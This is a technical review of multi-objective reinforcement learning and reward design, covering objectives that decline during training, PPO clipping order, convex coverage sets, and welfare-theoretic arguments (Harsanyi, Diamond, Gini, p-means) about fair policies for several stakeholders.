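The method improved all three averages in four of the nine combinations of algorithm and weighting. PAMA barely learned the task, with an accuracy of 0.34 to 0.38.

Multiplying every reward by the same factor changes the size of the updates, much like a learning-rate schedule. It does not change the relative weights, so this method can't be reaching policies that no weighting favours. Standard GRPO divides the rewards for each prompt by their standard deviation, which would cancel the factor, so the GRPO differences may be mostly due to chance.

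The other method does change the weights, based on how much the model improves overall from learning each objective. With GRPO, it produced a front that dominated those of all three baselines, and it took fewer training steps. This is good evidence that the method trains better. But its models beat the fixed-weight models on every objective, which suggests that the baselines were not fully trained, and three weightings are too few to show that no weighting would work.

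Earlier research on training one network for several tasks is a reason for caution. In *In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning*, Kurin, De Palma and colleagues (2022) found that adding up the losses, with standard regularisation and stabilisation, matched or beat complex multi-task optimisers in both supervised and reinforcement learning. They suggest that many of these optimisers work partly as regularisers.

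### When one objective gets worse

*Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment* (Lu and Jiang, 2026) examines runs in which some objectives improve while another declines. It compares nine existing algorithms, including weighted sums, a smooth Tchebycheff function and dynamic weighting, on models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. With the same three objectives on MATH-500, accuracy fell well below its peak in 19 of 30 runs on three small models, and 18 of those 19 runs used the two Qwen2.5 models. On Qwen3-1.7B-Base, most methods improved all three objectives.

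To check whether unstable reinforcement learning explained the decline, they trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Base on accuracy alone. It ended at 0.535, compared with 0.359 when trained on a weighted sum of accuracy, conciseness and clarity. Training on several objectives therefore caused most of the decline.

Lu and Jiang explain the direction of change with a formula like the one for the KL-penalised optimum. A small update multiplies each response's probability by $e^{\eta s}$, where $s$ is its combined score and $\eta$ the step size, and then normalises. To a first approximation, the expected reward on objective $m$ changes by

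$$\eta\,\operatorname{Cov}(r_m, s)$$

An objective therefore declines if, among the responses the model currently writes, those that do well on it tend to have low combined scores. This can happen even when the objectives don't conflict at the optimum. Suppose a model gives a long correct answer 50% of the time, a short wrong one 49% and a short correct one 1%. With a weight of 0.4 on accuracy and 0.6 on brevity, their combined scores are 0.4, 0.6 and 1. If the updates follow the formula exactly, accuracy falls from 51% to 34% when the total step size reaches 5, because short wrong answers replace long correct ones. It then rises to 98% at a total of 20, when nearly all answers are short and correct.

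If training stops at the low point, or never samples the rare good answer, this is a failure of optimisation. But the same numbers are the exact optima for KL penalties of $\beta = 1/5$ and $\beta = 1/20$. With the stronger penalty, the best policy is less accurate than the reference model, and the remedy is to change the weights or the penalty. A decline in one objective is not enough to tell which problem is present.

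Lu and Jiang's method, COVER, raises an objective's weight when its covariance falls below a target. With the highest target they tried, the weight on accuracy rose to 74% of the total. Final accuracy rose from 0.358 to 0.435, while conciseness fell from 0.959 to 0.859. The gain in accuracy was slightly smaller than the loss in conciseness, so COVER seems to have moved along a trade-off, and the original problem was at least partly one of tuning. The covariance also did not predict some declines. In a summarisation task, negative covariances were rare, yet coverage of the source fell from 0.241 to 0.054 as summaries shrank from 44 tokens to about 4.

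Most of the nine algorithms had the same trouble on the Qwen2.5 models, so the experiments don't show that the trouble is specific to weighted sums. They also don't show that the models were unable to represent better compromises.

### Non-linear functions inside PPO

A non-linear function could fill any gaps left by weighted sums only if training with it worked. In *Preference Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Ambadkar, Panda and colleagues (2026) report that it did not work with PPO, a common algorithm that limits how far each update can change the probability of an action. They tried a smooth maximum, a pull towards earlier good solutions, weights inspired by Nash bargaining, and a hybrid that was non-linear only when PPO's limit was inactive. All were unstable or lost the benefit of being non-linear. They argue that PPO's limit suits ordinary rewards, and that these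 functions change the size of the updates in ways the limit can't control.

This evidence is weaker than their other results because they give no scores for the failed methods. As they write it, the smooth maximum also gives more weight to the objective whose training signal is already largest, while a balanced compromise requires the reverse. Others have had more success. *Adaptive Smooth Tchebycheff Attention for Multi-Objective Policy Optimization* (Murillo-González, Ali and Liu, 2026) attributes the instability of the ordinary Tchebycheff function to abrupt switches between objectives, and develops a smooth version for PPO. *GraphAllocBench* also combines PPO with a smooth Tchebycheff function. Its gains on non-convex fronts fit the theory because the benchmark runs every policy deterministically.

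Ambadkar and colleagues' main experiment keeps weighted sums but applies the weights after PPO's clipping step. Suppose an action has an estimated advantage of +1 on one objective and −0.9 on the other, with equal weights, so the combined advantage is +0.05. If the action's probability has already risen past PPO's limit, clipping the combined advantage removes its effect on the update. Clipping each objective separately removes only the effect of the +1, so the other objective's weighted advantage of −0.45 pushes the probability back down.

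They compared the two orders on three simulated robots with two objectives each, over five random seeds:

| Robot | Hypervolume, weights first | Hypervolume, weights last |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Humanoid | 1.50 | 3.76 |
| Hopper | 1.23 | 1.30 |
| Ant | 1.53 | 1.91 |

The humanoid's front collapsed to a single point when the weights were applied first. Both versions combine the objectives linearly, so the large difference between them shows how much a training method can lose even when the front has no gaps. There is no theoretical reason to expect gaps here, since the policies are randomised.

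### An experiment that could separate the explanations

One could start with a problem small enough to solve exactly. For each of a few hundred prompts, one could sample 64 responses from the reference model, score them on every objective, and allow the trained model to choose only among these. The closed form then gives the optimum for every weighting. One could then train a network at the same weightings and measure how far its penalised values, rather than its raw rewards, fall below the optimum.

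To find out why, one could train the same network to imitate responses drawn from the exact optimum. If imitation succeeds where reinforcement learning failed, the network was large enough and the optimisation caused the failure. If imitation also fails with plenty of data, but succeeds with a larger network, the original network was too small.

The exact front of a full-sized language model is unknown, so the test has to start from a model C that some other method found and weighted sums apparently missed. The linear program used for convex pruning can determine whether any weights make C score higher than all the weighted-sum models. If some do, the next step is to train with those weights twice, starting once from C and once from the reference model. If the run from the reference model matches C, the problem was the earlier choice of weights, but if only the run from C does well, the problem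 was optimisation.

If no such weights exist, some lottery among the weighted-sum models is at least as good as C on every objective. One can then train a single network to imitate that lottery. If the network succeeds and beats C on every objective, C is not Pareto-optimal. If training repeatedly fails but succeeds with a larger network, that would be good evidence of a true gap. None of the language-model studies above made this comparison. Hu and colleagues came closest, with a network with one hidden unit.

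## Designing rewards for several stakeholders

The objectives so far have mostly been things that one user cares about, such as treasure and time, but they can also represent the interests of different stakeholders. A hospital or a language model developer can give each group of stakeholders its own reward function, so that a policy's value on objective $i$ is the expected utility of group $i$. The weights, which economists call welfare weights, then determine how much each group's gains count.

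Suppose there are two groups of equal size and three deterministic policies, each of which gives the groups the same utilities in every run:

| Policy | Group 1 | Group 2 | Score with equal weights |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 10 | 2 | 6 |
| B | 2 | 10 | 6 |
| C | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Even lottery between A and B | 6 on average | 6 on average | 6 |

With weight $w$ on group 1, A scores $2+8w$ and B scores $10-8w$. These scores add up to 12, so the higher one is always at least 6, while C scores 5 at every weighting. C is therefore unsupported, and the convex coverage set of these three policies excludes it. But C gives each group 5, while A and B each leave one group with 2.

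### Harsanyi's theorem

In 1955, the economist John Harsanyi argued that a society whose preferences meet a few modest-looking conditions has to use a weighted sum. Epstein and Segal (1992), in *Quadratic Social Welfare Functions*, give his premises:

- Each individual's preferences between lotteries satisfy the axioms of expected utility.
- Society's preferences between lotteries satisfy the same axioms.
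- Society is indifferent between two lotteries whenever every individual is.

Society's utility is then a weighted sum of the individuals' utilities. If society also prefers one lottery to another whenever the first is at least as good for everyone and better for someone, all the weights can be positive. Harsanyi's proof was incomplete, but others have since given rigorous ones.

The main idea is simple. Two lotteries that give every individual the same expected utility leave everyone indifferent, so society's utility can depend only on the vector of individual utilities. Call this function $W$. Mixing two lotteries averages the individuals' expected utilities, and it averages society's expected utility in the same proportions. For any two attainable vectors $\mathbf{x}$ and $\mathbf{y}$, and any $\lambda$ between 0 and 1,

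$$W(\lambda\mathbf{x} + (1-\lambda)\mathbf{y}) = \lambda W(\mathbf{x}) + (1-\lambda)W(\mathbf{y})$$

A function with this property on a convex set is a weighted sum plus a constant.

A policy is a lottery over runs, so a society that accepts the premises, including the stronger one about unanimous preferences, ranks policies by $\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{V}^{\pi}$ and never chooses an unsupported one. The premises exclude C because both groups expect more from an even lottery between the other two policies than from C, and they exclude it even if nobody can run that lottery. Levi's two conditions excluded $\pi_3$ for the same reason.

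The theorem doesn't determine the weights. Harsanyi argued separately for equal weights, using what Mongin and Pivato (2016), in *Social Evaluation Under Risk and Uncertainty*, call the Impartial Observer Theorem. In this argument, an observer has an equal chance of being any member of society, with that person's preferences. If the observer maximises expected utility, they rank policies by average utility. John Rawls objected both to the equal probabilities and to the use of expected utility behind such a "veil of ignorance". He defended the maximin principle, which ranks policies only by how the worst-off fare and would select C from the three policies.

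Mongin and Pivato emphasise that the theorem also extends poorly to cases where people disagree about probabilities. For example, suppose a policy gives the groups (10,2) if it rains and (2,10) if it doesn't. Group 1 is 90% sure of rain and group 2 is 90% sure of dry weather, so each expects 9.2. Both groups therefore prefer this policy to a sure (8,8), although whatever the weather, one of them will end up with 2 and the total will be 12 instead of 16. This problem doesn't appear in a MOMDP because the model has a single set of transition probabilities, which real stakeholders may not share.

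### Diamond's objection and Harsanyi's reply

In 1967, the economist Peter Diamond objected to the premise that society should follow the axioms of expected utility. Suppose a government can either give an indivisible good directly to one of two people with equal claims to it or toss a coin to decide who gets it. If both outcomes are equally good for society, the axioms imply that the coin toss is no better than choosing directly, since exactly one person gets the good either way. But many people would prefer the coin toss because it gives both a fair chance. Mongin (1994), in *Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem*, notes that Amartya Sen elaborated on this criticism in 1970 and that Harsanyi responded in 1975.

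According to Epstein and Segal, Harsanyi denied that lotteries make an allocation fairer. He added that even if randomness had value, artificial lotteries would be unnecessary, because accidents of birth and personal history already distribute advantages at random. He asked why a bureaucratic lottery should be fairer than "the great biological lottery produced by nature". A related objection is that anyone who wants a coin toss has the same reason to want another one afterwards, so the government would never hand over the good being allocated.

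Epstein and Segal reply that society can take into account the chance the loser had. In their example, two people share one indivisible unit of health and two units of money. Health gives its recipient a utility of 10, while one unit of money gives 2 and two units give 3. If society maximises the product of the two expected utilities, the best plan is to toss a coin for health and give each person one unit of money. But if society applies the same formula again after the toss, keeping to the plan gives $12 \times 2 = 24$, while giving all the money to the loser gives $10 \times 3 = 30$, so society abandons the plan. To prevent this, Epstein and Segal update the welfare function after the toss so that the original plan remains best. A mixture policy likewise needs to follow the policy it drew until the end of the run.

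They answer the point about nature in a similar way. Their axiom favours a lottery only between options that society considers equally good, and an earlier draw, including one by nature, may already have broken the tie. But their model doesn't specify how far back to count draws, so it can't settle whether someone born with poor health has already had a fair chance, which was much of Harsanyi's question.

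Epstein and Segal replace Harsanyi's premise with weaker axioms that include a preference for lotteries in cases like Diamond's. They prove that social welfare must then be a quadratic function of expected utilities, one that rewards balance. One family of such functions treats everyone alike:

$$W(\mathbf{u}) = \lambda\sum_i u_i^2 + \sum_{i \ne j} u_i u_j, \qquad 0 \le \lambda < 1$$

As $\lambda$ approaches 1, this becomes the square of the total, which ranks options as a plain sum does. The two-group example gives:

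| $\lambda$ | A or B | C | Even lottery |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 40 | 50 | 72 |
| 0.5 | 92 | 75 | 108 |
| 1 (plain sum) | 144 | 100 | 144 |

The lottery is the best option for every $\lambda$ below 1, while C beats A and B only when $\lambda$ is below about 0.19. Diamond's objection is therefore a reason to reject weighted sums as the rule for making the final choice, but it isn't a reason to choose C. If lotteries are available, every option the objection supports can be produced by mixing A and B, which are both in the convex coverage set. An argument for C has to be based on how equal the groups are after the draw.

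### Whether fair policies stay in the convex coverage set

A common way to reward equality is the generalised Gini welfare function. It sorts the stakeholders' values from lowest to highest and gives the largest weight to the lowest value. The weights thus belong to ranks instead of particular people. With weight 2/3 on the worse-off group and 1/3 on the better-off group, A scores $\tfrac{2}{3}\times 2 + \tfrac{1}{3}\times 10 \approx 4.67$. One can apply the function to expected values (SER) or to each run's outcome (ESR):

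| Option | Gini welfare of expected values | Average Gini welfare of outcomes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A or B | 4.67 | 4.67 |
| C | 5 | 5 |
| Even lottery | 6 | 4.67 |

As with Levi's two conditions, each of these approaches must violate one of Harsanyi's premises. Applying the function to expected values violates the premise that society's preferences satisfy expected utility theory, and applying it to outcomes violates unanimity.

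Siddique, Li and Cao claim in *Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Reinforcement Learning Conference, 2025) that fair policies remain in the convex coverage set when the welfare function is concave and piecewise linear, as the Gini function is. Their proposition is that some policy in the set has at least as much welfare, computed from expected values, as any other policy.

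The two-group example is a counterexample if policies must be deterministic. The convex coverage set is $\{A, B\}$, and both policies score 4.67, while C, which is outside the set, scores 5. C beats A and B only if the function puts a weight of more than 5/8 on the worse-off group, so the counterexample fails under a milder preference for equality.

The error is in the last step of the proof. The Gini function equals the lowest of several weighted sums, one for each way of assigning the weights to the stakeholders. Siddique and colleagues note that the convex coverage set contains a best policy for each assignment, and conclude that it must also contain a best policy for the Gini function. But different assignments can have different best policies. B is best when group 2 gets the 2/3 weight, with a weighted sum of 7.33, and A is best when group 1 gets it. Neither policy maximizes the Gini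 function, which is the lower of the two weighted sums.

The claim is true if policies may randomise and the set contains every policy that is best under some weighting, which is how Siddique and colleagues define it. Randomising makes the attainable values convex, so every Pareto-optimal policy is best under some weighting. A policy that maximises the Gini function is Pareto-optimal because the function increases with every stakeholder's value, so it belongs to the set. In the example, this policy is the even lottery, which ties for best under equal weights.

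But most algorithms return only a finite convex coverage set of deterministic policies. That set doesn't contain the lottery, so someone still has to create it by mixing policies from the set. Siddique and colleagues make nearly the same point in a figure, where mixtures of deterministic policies from the set achieve fairer results than any single one.

They also argue that policies should depend on past rewards, because an agent that compares only future rewards can end up with a less fair total, much like the simple Tchebycheff learner described earlier. This is a good reason to include past rewards during training, but it doesn't show that the final policy needs memory, because randomised policies can reach the same expected values without it.

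Siddique and colleagues tested three versions of envelope Q-learning that pick actions by Gini welfare on three tasks. One task was to manage sea otters and the abalone they eat, with the density of each species as an objective. The new methods had higher welfare than Pareto Conditioned Networks, GPI-LS and ordinary envelope Q-learning on every task, and adding randomised policies generally improved the results. These experiments don't test the claim about the convex coverage set, since the baselines weren't designed to maximise Gini welfare. A better test would compare the new methods with the fairest mixture of the baselines' policies.

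### What each set needs to know

The Pareto set depends only on how each stakeholder ranks the policies, so any increasing rescaling of one stakeholder's policy values leaves it unchanged. The rescaling must come after averaging over runs, because rescaling individual outcomes can change the ranking. Suppose one policy yields 0 or 10 with equal probability and another always yields 4. The first has the higher average, but averaging the square roots of the outcomes gives the first 1.58 and the second 2.

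The convex coverage set depends on more than how each group ranks the policies. Suppose an analyst rescales group 1's values in the two-group example from 2, 5 and 10 to 2, 8 and 10. Group 1 still ranks the policies in the same order, but policy C now has value (8,5) and is best when the weight on group 1 is between about 0.45 and 0.6. A nonlinear change of scale can therefore turn an unsupported policy into a supported one.

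A linear rescaling, which replaces $V_i$ with $a_iV_i + b_i$ for some positive $a_i$, doesn't change the convex coverage set over all weightings, even if each stakeholder uses a different $a_i$. Dividing each weight by $a_i$ and then rescaling the weights to sum to one restores the original comparisons. Mongin and Pivato explain that linear rescalings are the only ones that preserve the expected utility formula. If the stakeholders' utilities represent their preferences between lotteries, they are therefore defined precisely enough to determine the convex coverage set. If the numbers come from a satisfaction survey with answers from 1 to 5, they may mean little beyond their order, in which case only the Pareto set is reliable.

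A narrower weight set also requires a common unit. Suppose the designers admit weights on group 1 from 0.4 to 0.6, so both A and B are candidates. If group 1's values are then re-expressed in units that make them ten times as large, the same judgements correspond to weights from about 0.06 to 0.13. If the designers forget to restate the range, A is best at every weight from 0.4 to 0.6, and the change of units alone has removed B, group 2's favourite policy, from the candidates.

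One remedy is to scale each stakeholder's utility so that their worst option is worth 0 and their best is worth 1. This makes units irrelevant, but the comparison between two policies depends on which other policies are available. With equal weights, A and B tie on this scale. Adding a policy worth (18,0) widens both stakeholders' ranges, so A's scaled values now add up to 0.7 and B's to 1.

The Gini function depends on which group is worse off, so even adding a constant to one group's values can change which policy is fairest. If group 1's values all rise by 6, policies A, B and C score 6.67, 8.67 and 7, and B becomes the fairest instead of C.

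| Set or rule | Rescaling that leaves it unchanged | What the designer has to know |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pareto set | Any increasing rescaling of each stakeholder's policy values | How each stakeholder ranks the policies |
| Convex coverage set over all weightings | $a_iV_i + b_i$, with a different $a_i$ and $b_i$ for each stakeholder | How each stakeholder values lotteries |
| Weighted sum with fixed weights or a narrow range | $aV_i + b_i$, with the same $a$ for everyone | How one stakeholder's gain compares with another's |
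| Gini function | $aV_i + b$, with the same $a$ and $b$ for everyone | Also which stakeholder is worse off |

### Short lists for different ideas of fairness

People who agree that all stakeholders should count equally may still disagree about how much inequality to accept. Kim, Moondra and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating the Social Welfare Frontier*, represent this disagreement by a single number, $p$. The $p$-mean of $N$ positive values is

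$$f(\mathbf{x}, p) = \Big(\frac{1}{N}\sum_i x_i^p\Big)^{1/p}$$

The power mean with exponent $p$ is the ordinary average at $p = 1$. As $p$ approaches 0, it becomes the geometric mean, which ranks policies by Nash social welfare, and as $p$ approaches $-\infty$, it becomes the lowest value. A smaller $p$ therefore gives more priority to the worst-off stakeholders.

The algorithm returns a portfolio, a short list of policies that contains a nearly optimal one for every $p$ up to 1, meaning one that achieves at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the highest possible welfare. It starts at $p_0 = -\ln N/\ln(1/\alpha)$, which is about −4.5 for ten stakeholders and $\alpha = 0.6$. There, the $p$-mean is within a factor $\alpha$ of the lowest stakeholder value, so the best policy for $p_0$ is also nearly optimal for every smaller $p$. The algorithm then searches for the largest $p$ for which this policy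 is still nearly optimal, finds the best policy there, and repeats until $p$ reaches 1.

The algorithm doesn't have to check every $p$, because a $p$-mean never falls as $p$ rises. If a policy's welfare at $p = a$ is at least $\alpha$ times the best possible welfare at some higher $p = b$, then at every $p$ between $a$ and $b$ the policy's welfare is also at least $\alpha$ times the best possible for that $p$.

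The portfolio's size is at most proportional to $\ln\kappa/\ln(1/\alpha)$, where $\kappa$ is the ratio of the largest reward to the smallest. This bound doesn't depend on the number of stakeholders, but it grows quickly as the tolerance tightens. Raising $\alpha$ from 0.6 to 0.95 makes it about ten times as large. The guarantee applies under both SER and ESR. It assumes one can find the best policy for a given $p$. With a learning algorithm, it holds only relative to what that algorithm can achieve.

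Kim and colleagues applied the method to a health programme whose staff can contact only some of its participants. Different reward functions favour different groups, such as older or poorer people. With $\alpha = 0.60$, the portfolio contained three policies, which the staff could compare by their effects on each age and education bracket. Three policies are easy to discuss, but the guarantee at this $\alpha$ allows a loss of up to 40% of the attainable welfare for some values of $p$.

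A portfolio can be very different from a convex coverage set. If only the three deterministic policies in the two-group example are available, C alone is a portfolio for $\alpha = 0.8$, because its welfare is always 5 and the best possible is never above 6. The convex coverage set $\{A, B\}$ is not a portfolio for this $\alpha$, because the welfare of its best policy can be as low as 2 when C's is 5. If lotteries are available and the welfare function applies to expected values, the even lottery is optimal for every $p$, so it is a portfolio by itself. But $p$-means treat all stakeholders alike, so a portfolio may contain no good policy for someone who thinks that one group has a stronger claim.

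### Short lists of language models

The same group later developed a method for weighted sums. *Many Preferences, Few Policies* (Kim, Moondra and colleagues, 2026) describes its portfolio of language models as a relaxed convex coverage set. For every weighting, the portfolio must contain a model whose score is at least $1-\varepsilon$ times the best possible score, minus an allowance $\delta$. The score may include a penalty for departing from a reference model.

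The PALM algorithm starts with a grid of weightings. An evenly spaced grid approximates small weights poorly. With a spacing of 0.1, for example, moving from (0.95, 0.05) to the grid point (0.9, 0.1) doubles the smaller weight. PALM therefore spaces the points in proportion to the weights, except very close to zero, where this would require too many points. It then trains a model at a grid point only if the scores of its existing models don't guarantee that one of them is good enough there. Finally, it drops redundant models.

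PALM has two settings, $\mu$ and $\alpha$, and smaller values of either make the list longer and more accurate. With $d$ rewards, the size of the portfolio is at most

$$d\,\Big(2 + \frac{6}{\mu}\log\frac{1}{\alpha}\Big)^{d-1}$$

For $\mu = 0.1$ and $\alpha = 0.01$, this is about 560 models with two rewards and about 232,000 with three. Even then, $\varepsilon$ can be as large as 20%, so the theorem alone doesn't guarantee a list short enough to read. The practical case for PALM depends on its experiments, which used full fine-tuning, a less resource-intensive form of fine-tuning, and changes to text generation that required no retraining. Its portfolios generally came closer to the best score across weightings than portfolios of the same size with evenly spaced or random weights. PALM also trained far fewer models than the grid had points.

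If each reward represents one group of stakeholders, PALM gives the groups a list of supported compromises. It would never return C, because it only trains models to maximise weighted sums.

### Voting over policies

*Policy Aggregation* (Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia, 2024) adapts voting rules to avoid comparing stakeholders' utilities. Voters usually rank a short list of candidates, but an MDP has infinitely many randomised policies. The paper therefore ranks policies by volume in the set of all occupancy measures. A policy ranks highly for a stakeholder if a large share of this set is no better for them than that policy.

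For example, suppose a problem has one state and three actions, A, B and C. The occupancy measures then form a triangle of action probabilities. For each group, the even mixture of A and B is at least as good as 60% of this triangle, while C is at least as good as 37.5%. A is at least as good as all of it for group 1 and none of it for group 2. The Borda count adds these shares across the two groups, so the mixture gets 120%, A gets 100% and C gets 75%. A rule that maximizes the lowest share also selects the mixture.

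Multiplying one stakeholder's rewards by ten doesn't change any of these shares, so stakeholders gain nothing by exaggerating this way. Grünbaum's inequality, a result in geometry, also guarantees that, for any number of stakeholders, the policy at the centre of mass of the set is at least as good for each of them as $1/e$ (about 37%) of the set.

But the volumes depend on how the designer describes the problem. If the list of actions includes A twice, under two names, policies that favour group 1 take up more of the volume. Under the even mixture, group 1's share then falls from 60% to 32% and group 2's rises to 80%, so the rule that protects the lowest share would move towards A. The attainable values haven't changed, so the Pareto front and the value vectors in a convex coverage set would stay the same. A designer who uses volumes therefore needs a good reason for the particular list of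 actions.

### Fixing the weights before or after seeing the options

Fixing the weights in advance makes it harder for people to favour themselves. Once the two groups' representatives have seen A and B, group 1 has a reason to argue for a weight above 0.5 and group 2 for one below it. If they agree on weights before anyone knows which policies are possible, they are closer to the position of Harsanyi's impartial observer. Fixing the weights also means the developer has only one policy to train and check.

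The drawback is that people may not understand what they are agreeing to. In the example, moving the weight on group 1 from 0.49 to 0.51 switches the choice from B to A, and group 2 loses eight of its ten units. Similarly, Kim and colleagues point out that a user who considers helpfulness three times as important as harmlessness may find that a language model trained with weights of 0.75 and 0.25 doesn't behave as they intended. Roijers and colleagues note that decision analysts normally present the alternatives before asking about preferences.

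A designer can get some of both benefits by showing the options without the groups' names. A and B then look the same, and the committee chooses between an unequal split of 12 and an equal split of 10. This works only if the committee can't identify the groups from the numbers. If the committee prefers the unequal split, someone still has to decide who gets the larger share.

### Whether to allow lotteries

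A lottery is one way to make that decision. Epstein and Segal quote Judge Baldwin, who presided over the trial of Holmes, a seaman who had helped force passengers out of an overloaded longboat after a shipwreck in 1841. Baldwin thought the victims should have been chosen by lot, because this was the fairest method and the only protection against partiality. Besides being fair, a lottery leaves less room for corruption and prejudice. In the two-group example, it also raises both groups' expected utility from 5 to 6.

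The case against lotteries is strongest when the loss is large and nobody can make up for it later. The losing group gets 2 instead of the 5 it would have had under C, and having had a chance of winning doesn't help it afterwards. A lottery also requires commitment to the result, because the losers will want another draw, and a system that keeps reoptimising a welfare function may compensate them in ways that undo the plan, as in the example of health and money. If the decision recurs and affects the same groups each time, alternating between A and B gives both groups an average of 6 without randomness.

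### Whether to show unsupported compromises

If lotteries are available and the stakeholders care about expected utility, the designer can leave out C, because both groups do better with a lottery between A and B. Leaving it out is also reasonable without lotteries if the stakeholders accept Harsanyi's premises. If C were included, they might settle on it because it is easy to agree on, even though A or B scores higher under every weighting of their interests.

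But the stakeholders may reject those premises, and they can't choose C if the algorithm has already discarded it. C has the highest Gini welfare and the highest minimum of the three policies, so people who care about equality have good reason to want it. Whether C is supported also depends on the scale of each group's utilities, and the earlier change from 5 to 8 was enough to make it supported. Designers who are unsure of the scale could therefore discard a policy that would be best if the utilities were measured more accurately.

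For these reasons, when lotteries are ruled out or single outcomes matter, the better default is to show C and state how far its weighted score falls below the best policy's. The linear program used for convex pruning computes this gap at the weights most favourable to C. Here those are equal weights, where C scores 5 and the best policy scores 6. The list can also include the lottery that would give both groups 6 on average, with a note that one of them would actually receive 2.
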